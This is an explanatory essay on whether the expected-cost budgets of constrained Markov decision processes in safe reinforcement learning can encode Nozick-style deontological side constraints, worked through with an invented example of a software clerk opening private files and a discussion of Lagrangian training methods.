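# Can a cost budget encode a moral prohibition? Constrained Markov decision processes and deontological side constraints

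## What is a side constraint, and what is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions under uncertainty. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can on average, while keeping a second quantity, called cost, within a fixed budget on average. Operations researchers developed the theory for problems such as controlling telephone and data networks. The CMDP has since become the usual model of safe behaviour in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions to take.

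In moral philosophy, a side constraint forbids an agent from doing certain kinds of acts, such as killing an innocent person or reading someone's private papers, even when the forbidden act would do more good than any alternative.

CMDPs and side constraints look alike because both restrict an agent's pursuit of something of value. Some designers of artificial moral agents already build on this similarity. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses ordinary reinforcement learning for an agent's moral goals and proposes methods from safe reinforcement learning for its moral constraints. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) have an agent maximise the utility of its mission, such as getting quickly from A to B, subject to a prohibition written in deontic logic,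 the logic of obligation and permission. Whether a cost budget in particular can encode a prohibition depends on what each requires.

### Rewards, policies and discounting

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds constraints to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. It also has a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function r(s, a) that assigns a number to taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

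In an invented example, a software clerk answers requests that each require information from somebody's private file. The clerk can open the file without the owner's consent or wait for consent. Opening the file without consent earns a reward of 10. Waiting earns only 6, because the answer goes out late or incomplete. The clerk makes this choice in the state "request received, no consent yet".

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the clerk opens the file with probability p and waits otherwise. The average reward per request is then 6(1 − p) + 10p, or 6 + 4p. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, the policy is randomised.

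Most problems run over many steps, and the usual way to add up rewards over time is with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away adds 7.29 to the total. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. A clerk that faces an endless queue of requests, one per step, and opens every file collects 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which comes to 100; a clerk that always waits collects 60. Both the world and the policy may involve chance, so the agent maximises an expectation, the average over all the ways the process could go, each weighted by its probability:

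R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

An agent with only this objective opens every file.

### Adding a cost and a budget

A CMDP adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget d. For the clerk, opening a file without consent has cost 1 and waiting has cost 0. The 1 does not measure the owner's distress or the damages a court might award. It is a mark in a tally of forbidden acts. The agent's problem becomes:

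maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over all policies π

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) states the problem in this form but uses a different letter for the budget. The inequality is an expected-cost constraint, and a policy that satisfies it is feasible. For a single request, the clerk's expected cost is p. Over the endless queue, with γ = 0.9, the total cost is 10 for a clerk that opens every file, 1 for a clerk that opens only the first, and about 0.35 for a clerk that opens only the eleventh. Discounting applies to violations as well as rewards, so the same forbidden act counts for less the later it happens.

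The details vary between papers, and some differences matter for ethics. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed number of steps and no discounting, so a late violation weighs as much as an early one. It also requires costs to be non-negative, whereas *SGPC* (2026) allows any real-valued cost. A negative cost would be a credit that an agent could earn by one act and use up by another. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* mentions versions that replace the average with a measure of risk, so that rare and very costly episodes count for more.

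The sign convention can differ too. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an introduction to the mathematics, uses several extra reward functions, each of which must reach a minimum in expectation. Setting an extra reward to −c and its minimum to −d gives back the cost budget. The introduction also lists the actions available in each state, so a designer could instead restrict an agent by removing an action from the list. The standard CMDP keeps "open the file" on the list and assigns it a cost.

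The inequality restricts one number for the whole policy, computed in advance from the starting conditions. It contains no term for any particular file, owner or day.

This suits the problems for which operations researchers devised the model. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites for the definition. According to its publisher, Routledge, the book concerns a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Parts of the theory are older. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 1994, treats discounted problems with countably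 many states and actions. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* surveys the uses in telephony, data networks and cable television, where a controller has to decide, for example, which alternative route to take when the direct one is unavailable. Limiting an average makes sense in such a network, because a lost data packet wrongs nobody and an operator who promises a low loss rate can lose some packets and still keep the promise.

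Safe reinforcement learning adopted the mathematics of constrained Markov decision processes and gave the cost a new meaning. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* uses costs "to encode safety constraints". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hard constraints, cost budgets and safety requirements together as what safe reinforcement learning adds to the pursuit of reward. But a hard constraint and a cost budget may be very different, and moral philosophers have a developed vocabulary for describing the difference.

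### Nozick's distinction

Deontology is the family of moral theories that hold some choices to be wrong no matter how much good they lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts it with consequentialism, which holds that the right act is the one that brings about the most good. Its stock example is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If the choice has no other relevant effects, consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, while deontologists hold that the surgeon may not.

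The term "side constraint" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A consequentialist can count violations of rights as bad and aim to minimize them, a position Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". Nozick instead treated rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done" (quoted in *Constraints on Action*, a University at Buffalo course module). On his view, rights limit what each agent may do in pursuing any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of rights.

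The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes a case on which Nozick and a utilitarian of rights disagree. W is about to murder X, Y and Z, and A can prevent it only by killing B, who is innocent. A utilitarian of rights would tell A to kill B, because one violation is fewer than three. Nozick's view forbids it, because A complies with the constraint only by leaving B alone, even though W will then break it three times. Nozick's own example, which the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* retells, is violating an innocent person's rights to head off a mob that would violate many more.

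*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) notes that Nozick's side-constraint structure departs from consequentialism even when the consequentialist ranks rights by moral importance and defines the best outcome as their greatest overall fulfilment. The chapter criticises Nozick for sliding from "some" to "all" in his argument for libertarianism, but still calls the idea of a side constraint an advance in moral theory.

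Nozick's argument for side constraints starts from the separateness of persons. Someone may accept a painful treatment now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. When A sacrifices B for the sake of X, Y and Z, B loses and other people gain. Society is not a person who both bears the loss and gets the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Nozick finds the argument too quick, because a utilitarian need not believe in a social being and can simply hold that it is rational to minimise losses, whoever bears them. Nozick has to show that gains can balance losses only within a single life. He must then get from the claim that nobody has to make sacrifices for others to the claim that nobody may impose such sacrifices. If the argument succeeds, it counts against any rule that adds up wrongs done to different people and works with the sum.

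Side constraints are agent-relative. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, explains that everybody shares an agent-neutral reason, such as a reason to minimise harm, while an agent-relative reason makes essential reference to the agent who has it. The constraint on killing gives an agent a concern with its own actions rather than with how many killings there are. But agent-relativity is not enough to make something a side constraint. An agent might aim to minimise its own violations, and that aim would be agent-relative but still a goal. *Moral Goals vs. Side-Constraints* (2005), an essay by a consequentialist critic, anticipates the deontologist's reply that rights are not a goal of any sort, not even a private one. On this view, an option that would violate someone's rights is excluded from consideration.

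Ordinary moral rules have this form. Neumann (1982), in *Side Constraint Morality*, points out that the Ten Commandments do not tell anyone to maximise or minimise anything. Nor do they set a quota. The word "constraint" therefore means different things in the two fields. In optimisation, a constraint is any condition that a solution has to meet, and "at most three murders a year" would qualify. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, reserve the word for moral restrictions that may require an agent not to maximise the good and that do not arise from special relationships, such as those with family or friends. Moral constraints also differ from physical ones, since the clerk is able to open the file even though it is prohibited from doing so.

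### Absolute and threshold deontology

Deontologists disagree about whether high enough stakes can override a prohibition. An absolute constraint holds no matter what. McNaughton and Rawling give the example of Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally taught that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Threshold deontology, which Brink calls moderate, holds that a prohibition applies only until enough is at stake. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two, but killing one innocent person to save a vast number might be permissible. In *Deontology*, Rawling describes this as a disagreement about the strength of reasons. Absolutists take the reason against killing an innocent person to be infinitely strong, while threshold deontologists take it to be finite but still able to outweigh a good deal of value on the other side. Nozick left open in a footnote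 whether rights may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

With a threshold, a deontologist doesn't have to let a city perish to keep one promise, but thresholds have well-known problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on deontology asks why the threshold for torturing an innocent person should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. It also describes a strange consequence. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, an agent might gain permission to kill an innocent person and save them all by dragging one more person into danger. Some threshold deontologists use a fixed threshold, while others use a sliding scale, on which a graver wrong needs more at stake to justify it. The sliding scale may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own acts.

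A threshold is easily mistaken for a budget because each is a number at which a restriction stops. But a threshold is an amount of good to secure or harm to avert, above which the prohibition lifts, while a budget is an amount of violation. If the threshold for killing is a thousand lives and nine hundred are at stake, a threshold deontologist forbids the killing, even if nobody has killed anyone all year.

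A budget is not quite a utilitarianism of rights either. A utilitarian of rights wants as few violations as possible, but in a CMDP there is no gain from lowering a policy's expected cost further once it is below d. Nozick's two categories alone therefore do not determine how to classify a cost budget.

### Five tests

Five questions help to decide whether a given formal rule encodes a side constraint. The example of the clerk illustrates each one.

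1. Does the rule forbid each act of the relevant kind, or does it limit a total? A limit on the total or average amount of violation, which leaves open which violations occur, is an aggregate harm target. One way to check is to pick a particular file that the clerk opened without consent and ask whether the rule, taken alone, prohibited that act.

2. Can good conduct offset a violation? Suppose the clerk has waited for consent ninety-nine times. The question is whether its record makes any difference to the hundredth file. Nozick himself complicates the matter, because in one chapter he allows an agent to cross another person's boundaries without consent if it duly compensates that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Nozick finds this hard to reconcile with his insistence that people be used only with their consent. Even so, the compensation he has in mind goes to the person whose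 boundary the agent crossed. Considerate treatment of ninety-nine other owners is not compensation of that kind.

3. Does permission vary with the gain? Raise the reward for opening the file from 10 to 1,000, leave everything else alone, and see whether an act that the rule prohibited has become permissible.

4. May the agent commit one violation to prevent others? Imagine that opening one file today would stop a colleague from opening five tomorrow, or would stop the clerk itself from doing so. A side constraint forbids today's act in both versions, a verdict so puzzling to many philosophers that they speak of a paradox of deontology.

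5. Does the rule attach to acts or to outcomes? The clerk might incur a cost when it opens a file, or whenever a file lies open to someone without permission, whoever opened it. Rawling warns against drawing this line too simply. A consequentialist can count acts among the outcomes, and a prohibition on killing can be restated as a prohibition on bringing about a state of affairs in which one kills. The agent's own part in the event has to matter in the right way, and deontologists differ over whether that part lies in what the agent intends, in what it causes, or in both. A clerk that opens the wrong file by mistake would be a hard case for them.

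An absolutist wants a rule that forbids each act, allows no offsetting, applies however large the gain, forbids one violation even to prevent several, and attaches to what the agent does. Threshold deontologists would relax the tests about gain and prevention, but only when the stakes are high. Most of them would let the clerk open one file if that were the only way to prevent a massacre or the theft of a million other files, but they would still forbid opening it to get a reward of 10 instead of 6. They have no reason to relax the other three tests, because a catastrophe that justifies one act does not permit others, and a good record does not meet the threshold. If the threshold depends on how serious the wrong is, much lower stakes would justify opening a file than killing, so a designer who wanted a threshold would have to set one for each kind of wrong.

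## What does a limit on average cost allow an agent to do?

A cost budget limits an average, and very different behavior can produce the same average. The expected cost of the clerk's policy averages over the clerk's random choices, the requests it receives, and possible events that did not happen. If costs can be negative, good acts can also offset bad ones. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cumulative cost "does not imply that each executed action is safe". The kind of averaging determines which unsafe actions the agent can still take. The calculations about the clerk are illustrations and do not come from a published study.

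### Averaging over random choices

Suppose the clerk handles a single request under a budget of d = 0.1. If it opens the file with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is p. Both rise with p, so the best policy uses the whole budget. The clerk opens the file with probability 0.1 and earns 6.4 on average.

No deterministic policy does as well. A clerk that always waits earns 6 and leaves the budget unused, while one that always opens the file earns 10 at ten times the permitted cost. In an ordinary MDP, an agent never needs to randomise, because a mixture of two policies earns no more than the better of the two. With a constraint, the better policy may exceed the budget while a mixture stays within it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that an agent restricted to deterministic policies can lose as much as the whole difference in value between the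 best and worst policies.

An optimal policy needs little randomness. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) that a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. So with one budget, a clerk that can face hundreds of situations has to randomise between two actions in at most one of them.

In some problems an agent doesn't need randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, for long-run averages with a single constraint, a policy that rotates between actions in a fixed pattern is also optimal. For the clerk, that would mean opening every tenth file. With discounting, the agent can instead use the whole budget at the start. Suppose the clerk has an endless queue of requests, a discount factor of 0.9 and a total budget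 of 1. Opening each file with probability 0.1 is optimal and brings a reward of 64 at a cost of 1. Opening the first file for certain and none afterwards brings the same reward at the same cost, so it is also optimal.

These policies spread the risk among file owners differently. A random choice exposes every owner to the same risk, which might be the fairest way to choose victims if there must be some, but fairness does not explain why the clerk may open anybody's file. If an owner asks whether the clerk was allowed to open their file without consent, the answer under all of these policies is that the clerk kept within its budget.

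*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises a practical objection to randomising. If chance decides what a customer of a website sees, the operator will find it hard to explain or answer for the result. But if a designer insists on a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state, even checking whether any such policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

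The budget behaves like a prohibition in one respect, because a larger reward for a violation does not increase the amount of violation permitted. If the reward for opening the file rises from 10 to 1,000, the best policy still opens it with probability 0.1. However, when some requests offer larger rewards than others, the size of the rewards can affect which files the clerk opens.

### Averaging over occasions

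Let the clerk gain 4 from opening the file in half of all requests and 20 in the other half. These are gains over waiting, and the clerk can tell which kind of request it has. Write p₄ and p₂₀ for the probabilities of opening the file in the two cases. The constraint is now

0.5 p₄ + 0.5 p₂₀ ≤ 0.1

Opening high-gain files adds 20 to the reward per unit of expected cost, while opening low-gain files adds only 4. The best policy therefore opens a high-gain file with probability 0.2 and never opens a low-gain one. This raises the average reward by 2, whereas using the budget on low-gain files would raise it by 0.4.

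Now suppose that high-gain requests become rare and make up 5% of the total. The clerk can open the file in every one of them and use only half of its budget. It uses the other half on low-gain files, which it opens with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. In general, if a share q of requests is high-gain and q is at least d, the clerk opens high-gain files with probability d/q and leaves the others alone. If q is smaller than d, it opens every high-gain file and opens low-gain files with probability (d − q)/(1 − q). With d = 0.1 the results are:

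| Share of requests with a gain of 20 | Chance that the clerk opens a high-gain file | Chance that it opens a low-gain file | Share of all files opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0 | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 0 | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 9.1% | 10% |

Consider somebody whose file falls in the low-gain group. If a tenth or more of all requests are high-gain, the clerk never opens her file without consent. If only one request in a hundred is high-gain, it opens her file about one time in eleven. Her file, her wishes and the clerk's gain from ignoring them are the same in both cases. All that has changed is how often the clerk handles somebody else's more tempting file. (In economic terms, the price of a unit of budget has fallen from 20 to 4.)

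People whose files bring the clerk the most gain are least protected when such files are rare. Suppose that medical records come up in 1% of requests and that opening one brings the largest gain. The clerk then opens every medical record without consent and has nine-tenths of its budget left. A limit on average cost gives no protection in situations that arise less often than the budget allows violations, provided that the agent commits few enough violations the rest of the time.

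A designer could respond with a separate budget for each kind of request. The clerk could then no longer apply the allowance for ordinary files to medical records, but with a 10% budget for medical records, it could still use that budget on the most profitable tenth of them. The designer would then have to divide medical records into kinds as well, and could keep dividing until every file had its own budget.

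In CMDPs generally, the best action in one state can depend on how often the agent visits another. An ordinary MDP always has a single policy that is optimal from every starting state, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that a CMDP may have no such policy among those that depend only on the current state.

### Averaging over branches

Expected cost also averages over the different ways events can unfold. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that incurs no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

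They also ran five standard algorithms on simulated robot-navigation tasks with a budget of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. This is limited evidence about averaging because almost all of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so their bad episodes reflect a failure to enforce the constraint as much as the latitude it gives. Only Constrained Policy Optimization, on one of the tasks, stayed within the budget on average. Its mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, and it collected very little reward.

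In a robot-navigation task, an episode may have a high cost just because of an unlucky obstacle layout. More troubling, a limit on average cost can make what the agent is allowed to do in one branch depend on branches it never enters. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives the standard example, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces its numbers.

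The agent starts in state x, where it has nothing to decide. With probability one half, it enters chain 1, a set of states it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y and chooses between two actions. Action a leads to chain 2, which pays $10 per step. Action b leads to chain 3, which pays $20 per step and puts the agent in bad states 10% of the time. The constraint limits the expected share of time in bad states, calculated from x, to 12.5%.

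If the agent plans to choose b at y, the expected share of time in bad states is half of 20% plus half of 10%, or 15%. This exceeds the 12.5% limit, so the agent has to choose a. But an agent that started at y under the same limit would choose b, which earns more reward and involves bad states only 10% of the time. The best action at y therefore depends on whether the agent started there or came from x.

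This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, which most methods for solving MDPs rely on. Under this principle, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state the agent reaches while following it. An agent can therefore plan backwards from the end and ignore how it got to each state. In Haviv's example, the plan that is optimal from x is no longer optimal once the agent reaches y.

The clerk can face the same situation. Suppose that half of all clerks go to an office where a faulty system opens 20% of files without consent, whatever the clerk does. The other half go to a sound office, where they can choose between a cautious procedure and a fast one that opens 10% of files without consent. The limit is 12.5%, averaged over both offices. A clerk in the sound office may not use the fast procedure. If the faulty system opened only 15% of files, the average would be exactly 12.5%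 and the clerk could use it. How the clerk may treat the people whose files it handles therefore depends on how often a system in another office fails.

### Does a modified constraint answer the worry?

Chong and colleagues reply that the agent's policy is still optimal at y, but for a different problem. Chain 1 uses up half of 20%, or 10 percentage points, of the 12.5% that the constraint allows. That leaves 2.5 points for what happens after y. The agent reaches y only half of the time, so the limit there is 2.5% / 0.5, or 5%. Action b puts the agent in bad states 10% of the time, which breaks this limit, so a is the right choice. They prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal at every state it can reach, if the constraint there accounts for what the policy does in the other branches.

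In *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) show how an agent can keep track of the changing limit in problems with a fixed number of steps. They treat the limit as part of the state. At each chance event, the limit can rise in some branches and fall in others, provided the changes average zero, and at the end the agent must meet its current limit with certainty. Applied to Haviv's numbers, this method raises the limit from 12.5% to 20% in chain 1 and lowers it to 5% at y. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) use a similar method for a broader class of risk constraints. They call agents' behaviour "irrational" when the agents assess risk inconsistently over time, and they propose a policy under which the agent carries its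 remaining risk allowance from step to step.

These results show that the agent need not contradict itself, since an agent that remembers its limit can make a plan at x and follow it at y without regret. The moral worry is where the limit comes from. Chong and colleagues describe the agent as having "spent" part of the constraint on the way from x to y, yet it need not have visited any bad states along the way. The limit at y is lower to make up for violations that would have happened in chain 1. If a person at y asked why the agent may or may not do something to her, the answer would be about events that did not happen.

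A defender of the budget could say that averaging over possible outcomes is a normal part of planning, as when an insurance company averages over many possible years to decide what cover it can offer. The comparison works if the thing averaged belongs to one party, as the company's profits do. It fails for violations that fall on different people, according to Nozick's argument from the separateness of persons.

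Chong and colleagues do not think that their own reply would satisfy Haviv. They quote Shapiro's standard of consistency, that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. They also construct an example in which the limit becomes looser instead of tighter. Someone planning for retirement must keep the expected share of time spent broke to at most 0.3. The planner has a small chance ε of winning a lottery, and after a win can either squander the money or save it. The limit on time spent broke after a win is 0.3 + 0.1(1/ε − 1). If the chance of winning is one in a hundred, the limit is 10.2, which restricts nothing, because a share of time cannot exceed 1. For any chance below one in eleven, the optimal policy is to squander the money. Winning is so unlikely that whatever happens afterwards hardly affects the average, which is also why the clerk opens every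 one of its rare medical records.

Haviv's remedy was to require the limit to hold on every course of events, but no policy can do this in his example, because chain 1 breaks the limit whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues propose that constraints should cover only what the agent's decisions can affect. The limit would then apply only to chains 2 and 3, and b would be the best action from both x and y. This brings the budget closer to a side constraint, because the clerk in the sound office no longer has to compensate for a faulty system elsewhere. But it does not help the owners of low-gain files in the earlier example. The clerk opens the high-gain files itself, so its decisions affect both kinds of file, and how it treats one kind still depends on how common the other is.

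Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found the same effect in agents that cannot observe their surroundings perfectly. In their example, a rover has to cross a cave through one of two tunnels with an expected cost of at most 5. Rocky ground damages its wheels, at a cost of 10. Tunnel A is the more rewarding route, but it has an even chance of being rocky. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected cost of tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A, even when the sensor reports rocks, has an expected cost of 5 and stays within the limit.

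That policy is optimal in a simplified version of the problem, where it earns a reward of 12. Half of the time, the rover drives into a tunnel that it believes to be rocky, even though it could take another route and stay within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The policy is deterministic, so a ban on random choices would not prevent this behaviour.

Ho and colleagues measured how often this happens by running a standard planning algorithm on six problems and counting the runs in which the accumulated cost, as estimated from the agent's observations, exceeded the whole budget. Depending on the problem, 36% to 75% of runs did. Replanning at each step prevented these violations in the simplified cave but cut the reward from 12 to about 6, because the agent kept abandoning plans it had already begun. An algorithm that applied the limit after every possible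 history earned a reward of 10 with no such violations.

The stricter limit removes the averaging over branches, but it still permits some violations, since a rover with an unused allowance of 5 may choose to do damage worth 5.

### Negative costs

So far, no act has had a cost below zero. But *SGPC* permits negative costs, and *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) allows costs between −1 and 1.

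A designer might use a negative cost to encourage good conduct. Suppose the clerk can encrypt a file while it waits for consent, at no loss of reward, and the designer gives this a cost of −0.1. Suppose also that the designer sets the budget to zero, hoping to rule out unauthorised opening altogether. If the clerk opens a share p of files and encrypts the rest, its average cost per request is

p − 0.1(1 − p)

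The expected cost is zero when p, the clerk's probability of opening a file without authorisation, is 1/11, or about 9%, because the credit from ten encryptions offsets one unauthorised opening. Without the credit, a budget of zero would have ruled out unauthorised openings entirely. The credit was meant to promote care, but it lets the clerk make a limited share of them.

An agent may earn credit even without doing anything good. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes a problem with two states, left and right, in which only the immediate step counts. On the left, the agent can stay put or move to the right. Moving brings a reward of 1 but subtracts 1 from a second total, which has to be at least zero on average. On the right, the agent can only stay, which adds 1 to that total, so it earns all of its credit just by starting there. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the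 time, it can make the forbidden move in a quarter of those cases. If it starts there 60% of the time, it can do so in two-thirds of them, and if it starts there half of the time or less, it can always do so.

Requiring costs to be non-negative does not by itself solve the problem. When the number of requests is fixed, a designer can add 0.1 to every cost and 0.1 per request to the budget without changing which policies are feasible. Encryption then costs 0, opening a file costs 1.1, and the budget is 0.1 per request. No cost is negative, but the clerk can still open one file in eleven. A budget of zero with credits (negative costs) is therefore equivalent to a positive budget without them. Before treating a budget of zero as a ban, a designer has to check whether any act available to the agent has a negative cost.

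Credits also let an agent offset a violation at one time with good conduct at another. Gan and Mandal warn that, under an ordinary budget, low costs early on can offset high costs later. Their alternative limits the expected future cost after every history the agent can reach, so past good conduct can't offset a later violation. But because their costs can be negative, expected good conduct in the future can still offset a violation now. With a discount factor of 0.95, a clerk that opens one file today and encrypts every file from tomorrow onwards has a total expected cost of 1 − 1.9, or −0.9, which is below a limit of zero. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses a separate limit for each step, which prevents an agent from offsetting excess cost at one step with lower cost at another.

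### A budget compared with a threshold

When exactly a tenth of requests are high-gain, the clerk opens every high-gain file and no others. Somebody who watched it might take it for a threshold deontologist that ignores a prohibition only when enough is at stake. To see the difference, compare it with a clerk that opens a file without consent if and only if the gain is above 10. (An actual threshold would be far higher.)

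If half of all requests are high-gain, the threshold clerk opens all of those files, while the budget clerk opens only one in five. If only 1% of requests are high-gain, the threshold clerk opens 1% of all files. The budget clerk still opens 10%, and nine-tenths of those are low-gain files that the threshold clerk would leave closed. Replacing a threshold with a budget therefore makes the stakes required for a violation, rather than the number of violations, vary with circumstances.

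The budget clerk also distinguishes between cases that a threshold deontologist would treat alike. If it opens one high-gain file in five, it treats one of five requests with the same stakes as permitting a violation and the other four as forbidding it. On a threshold view, if the stakes justify the act in one of these cases, they justify it in all five.

If every gain were a million times larger, even the low-gain requests would be matters of life and death. The threshold clerk would then open every file, but the budget clerk would act as before, because its policy depends only on how the gains rank. A limit on average cost can therefore be both too permissive and too strict. It lets the clerk open some files just to save a little time, and if every request is an emergency, it makes the clerk wait for consent in nine out of ten. A budget of 0.1 lets the clerk prevent every catastrophe only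 if catastrophes arise in at most a tenth of requests.

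## How do Lagrangian and trust-region methods enforce the budget?

We can find the clerk's best policy with one line of algebra because the example states every reward and probability. Linear programming can find an optimal policy when the designer knows the whole model and the number of states is finite, as Achiam, Held and colleagues note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). A walking robot has infinitely many states, and its designers cannot specify exactly how its surroundings will respond, so it has to learn by trial and error. Its policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters a little at a time. Lagrangian methods keep the average cost near the budget by subtracting an adjustable multiple of the cost from the reward. Trust-region methods restrict each change to the policy.

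### An adjustable price

Lagrangian methods, or primal-dual methods, fold the budget into the objective. Write R(π) for a policy's expected total reward and C(π) for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative and acts as the price of one unit of cost. Training looks for a policy that makes L as large as possible and a multiplier that makes it as small as possible. A saddle point is a pair at which neither can do any better. For the clerk with a budget of 0.1, the saddle point is p = 0.1 and λ = 4, because opening a file earns 4 more than waiting. (At that price every value of p does equally well, so the price alone does not determine the policy.)

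The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Change the policy slightly, so as to raise reward minus λ times cost.
2. Run the new policy and measure its average cost, C.
3. Raise λ if C is above the budget and lower it if C is below, but never to less than zero.

The third step has a simple formula, in which K sets how fast the price moves:

λ ← max(0, λ + K (C − d))

To work through this by hand, suppose K is 10 and each policy update adds 0.1 × (4 − λ) to p, so the clerk opens more files when the net reward for opening one, 4 − λ, is positive and fewer when it is negative. The clerk starts exactly on budget, with p = 0.1, but λ starts too low, at 3.

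| Update | Price during the update | New chance of opening a file | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 10% | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 10% | 3 |

The Lagrange multiplier keeps rising as long as the clerk is over budget. By the time p has fallen back to 10%, the multiplier is too high, so p keeps falling. After six updates the clerk is back where it started, and the cycle repeats forever.

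The penalty also falls when the clerk opens fewer files than the budget allows. At updates 4 and 5 the clerk opens none, so the algorithm cuts the penalty from 5 to 3, which makes opening files worthwhile again. A supervisor who enforced a prohibition this way would relax it whenever the staff had gone a while without breaking it.

PPO-Lagrangian, a standard version of the method, improves the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, uses the same kind of adjustable penalty weight. Reward constrained policy optimization, from 2018, changes the weight much more slowly than the policy. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, explain that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy within the budget only under extra assumptions, such as that every local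 optimum is within the budget. Because the weight changes slowly, the agent may also go through many over-budget policies before the penalty takes full effect.

Designers have to choose λ's starting value, its learning rate and sometimes a cap. For the PPO-Lagrangian agents in its comparisons, *RECREG* (2026) starts λ at 10 or 100, uses a learning rate of 0.01 and caps λ at 100. A cap can undo a budget's protection against larger rewards. If the reward for opening a file rises from 10 to 1,000, λ has to reach 994 to keep the clerk at one file in ten. With a cap of 100, opening a file always scores higher than not opening it, even after the penalty, so training pushes the clerk to open every one. A designer can avoid this by scaling down the rewards or raising the cap, provided they know roughly how much reward a violation could bring.

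### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings in terms of control theory. The usual update makes λ a running total of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. A controller of this kind responds late and tends to overshoot. The remedy is to add two terms that engineers have long used for the same problem:

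λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess, C − d, I is the running total of excesses, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if cost has fallen. The proportional term, K_P Δ, raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the agent goes over budget and removes that increase as soon as the agent is back within it. The derivative term, K_D ∂, raises the multiplier while cost is still rising towards the budget.

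Suppose the clerk starts as before, with K_I = 10, K_P = 10 and no derivative term. The first update again takes p to 20%. The running total now contributes 4 to the price and the proportional term adds 1, so the price is 5 instead of 4. The second update brings p back to 10%, so the proportional term falls to zero and the price settles at 4. These numbers suit the example unusually well. With K_P = 5, the swings take several updates to die out.

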